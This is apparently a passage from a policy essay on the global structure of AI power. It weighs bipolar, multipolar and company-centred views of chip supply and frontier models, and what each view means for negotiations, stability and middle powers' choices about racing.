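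The **multipolar** view depends on the doubtful premise that countries in the chip supply chain can act independently. ASML, TSMC and the South Korean memory makers could each stop production of the most advanced AI chips, which seems to give their home countries vetoes. But Washington can restrict ASML's sales, while no Dutch government has tried to stop ASML from selling to factories that serve American companies. A veto also does not give a country the ability to build AI itself. Buyers elsewhere can choose between suppliers, but anyone who wants a near-frontier model has to choose an American or a Chinese one.

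**Company poles** are plausible because companies build the models and own the chips. BISA (2026), in a summary of a British workshop on AI policy, treats American companies' control over supply chains and information as a potential strategic vulnerability for other states. A decision by Microsoft may matter more to a hospital in Lisbon than one by most governments. But Bremmer's idea does badly on the third test. Anthropic switched off its best models after a single government order, and Meta had to undo its purchase of Manus because Beijing objected. The companies have power over customers and small states, but much less over the two governments that can cut off their chips, deals or exports.

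Unbalanced bipolarity best describes who can build frontier models. Hardware is closer to multipolar, though one country has influence over most of the vetoes. The use of AI in the wider economy has many participants and no clear poles yet.

### Why the description matters for policy

A government that misjudges the structure will negotiate with the wrong parties. Who has to agree depends on the aim:

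| Aim | Whose agreement is needed |
|---|---|
| Limiting or slowing frontier training | The United States and China |
| Keeping advanced chipmaking tools from China | The United States, the Netherlands and Japan |
| Stopping chip smuggling and unlicensed rentals | The United States and the countries that host data centres |
| Keeping dangerous abilities out of open-weight models | Every country whose labs publish strong models |
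| Common testing standards | The countries with frontier labs and most of their large markets |

A bipolar structure helps with the first aim, because two governments can agree more easily than twenty. They would also have to bind their own companies, which both have shown they can do. A middle power that wants such an agreement would probably achieve more by supplying neutral tests and inspectors than by asking for an equal vote.

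Washington has already lost goodwill by treating the chip contest as purely two-sided, as allied protests against the AI Diffusion Rule showed. It now needs the countries that host data centres to help enforce the November 2026 rule. If it loses their trust, more of them will hedge with Chinese models and, once Huawei can export in quantity, with Chinese chips.

Countries that want the best chips have almost no alternative to American ones, but they have much more choice in models, since free Chinese weights are only months behind. Believers in US primacy may therefore overestimate how readily others will accept American terms. Demanding that countries leave rival initiatives, as the draft State Department letter did, could work with a country waiting for Nvidia chips but fail with one that mainly needs a cheap chatbot in its own language.

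The structure also affects how dangerous the rivalry is. Waltz thought bipolar systems were the most stable, because two powers watch each other closely and adjust quickly. Dale Copeland disagreed, arguing that bipolar systems become dangerous when one power pulls ahead of the other. AI gives some reason to share his worry, because neither government knows exactly how large the gap is or what the other's labs have not released, and a government that expected to fall permanently behind might take risks to prevent it.

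Middle powers also have to choose whether to compete at the frontier. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster, so a European or Japanese push to the frontier could make everyone less safe. Building better tests, industrial applications or chip components would give those countries bargaining power without adding another team.
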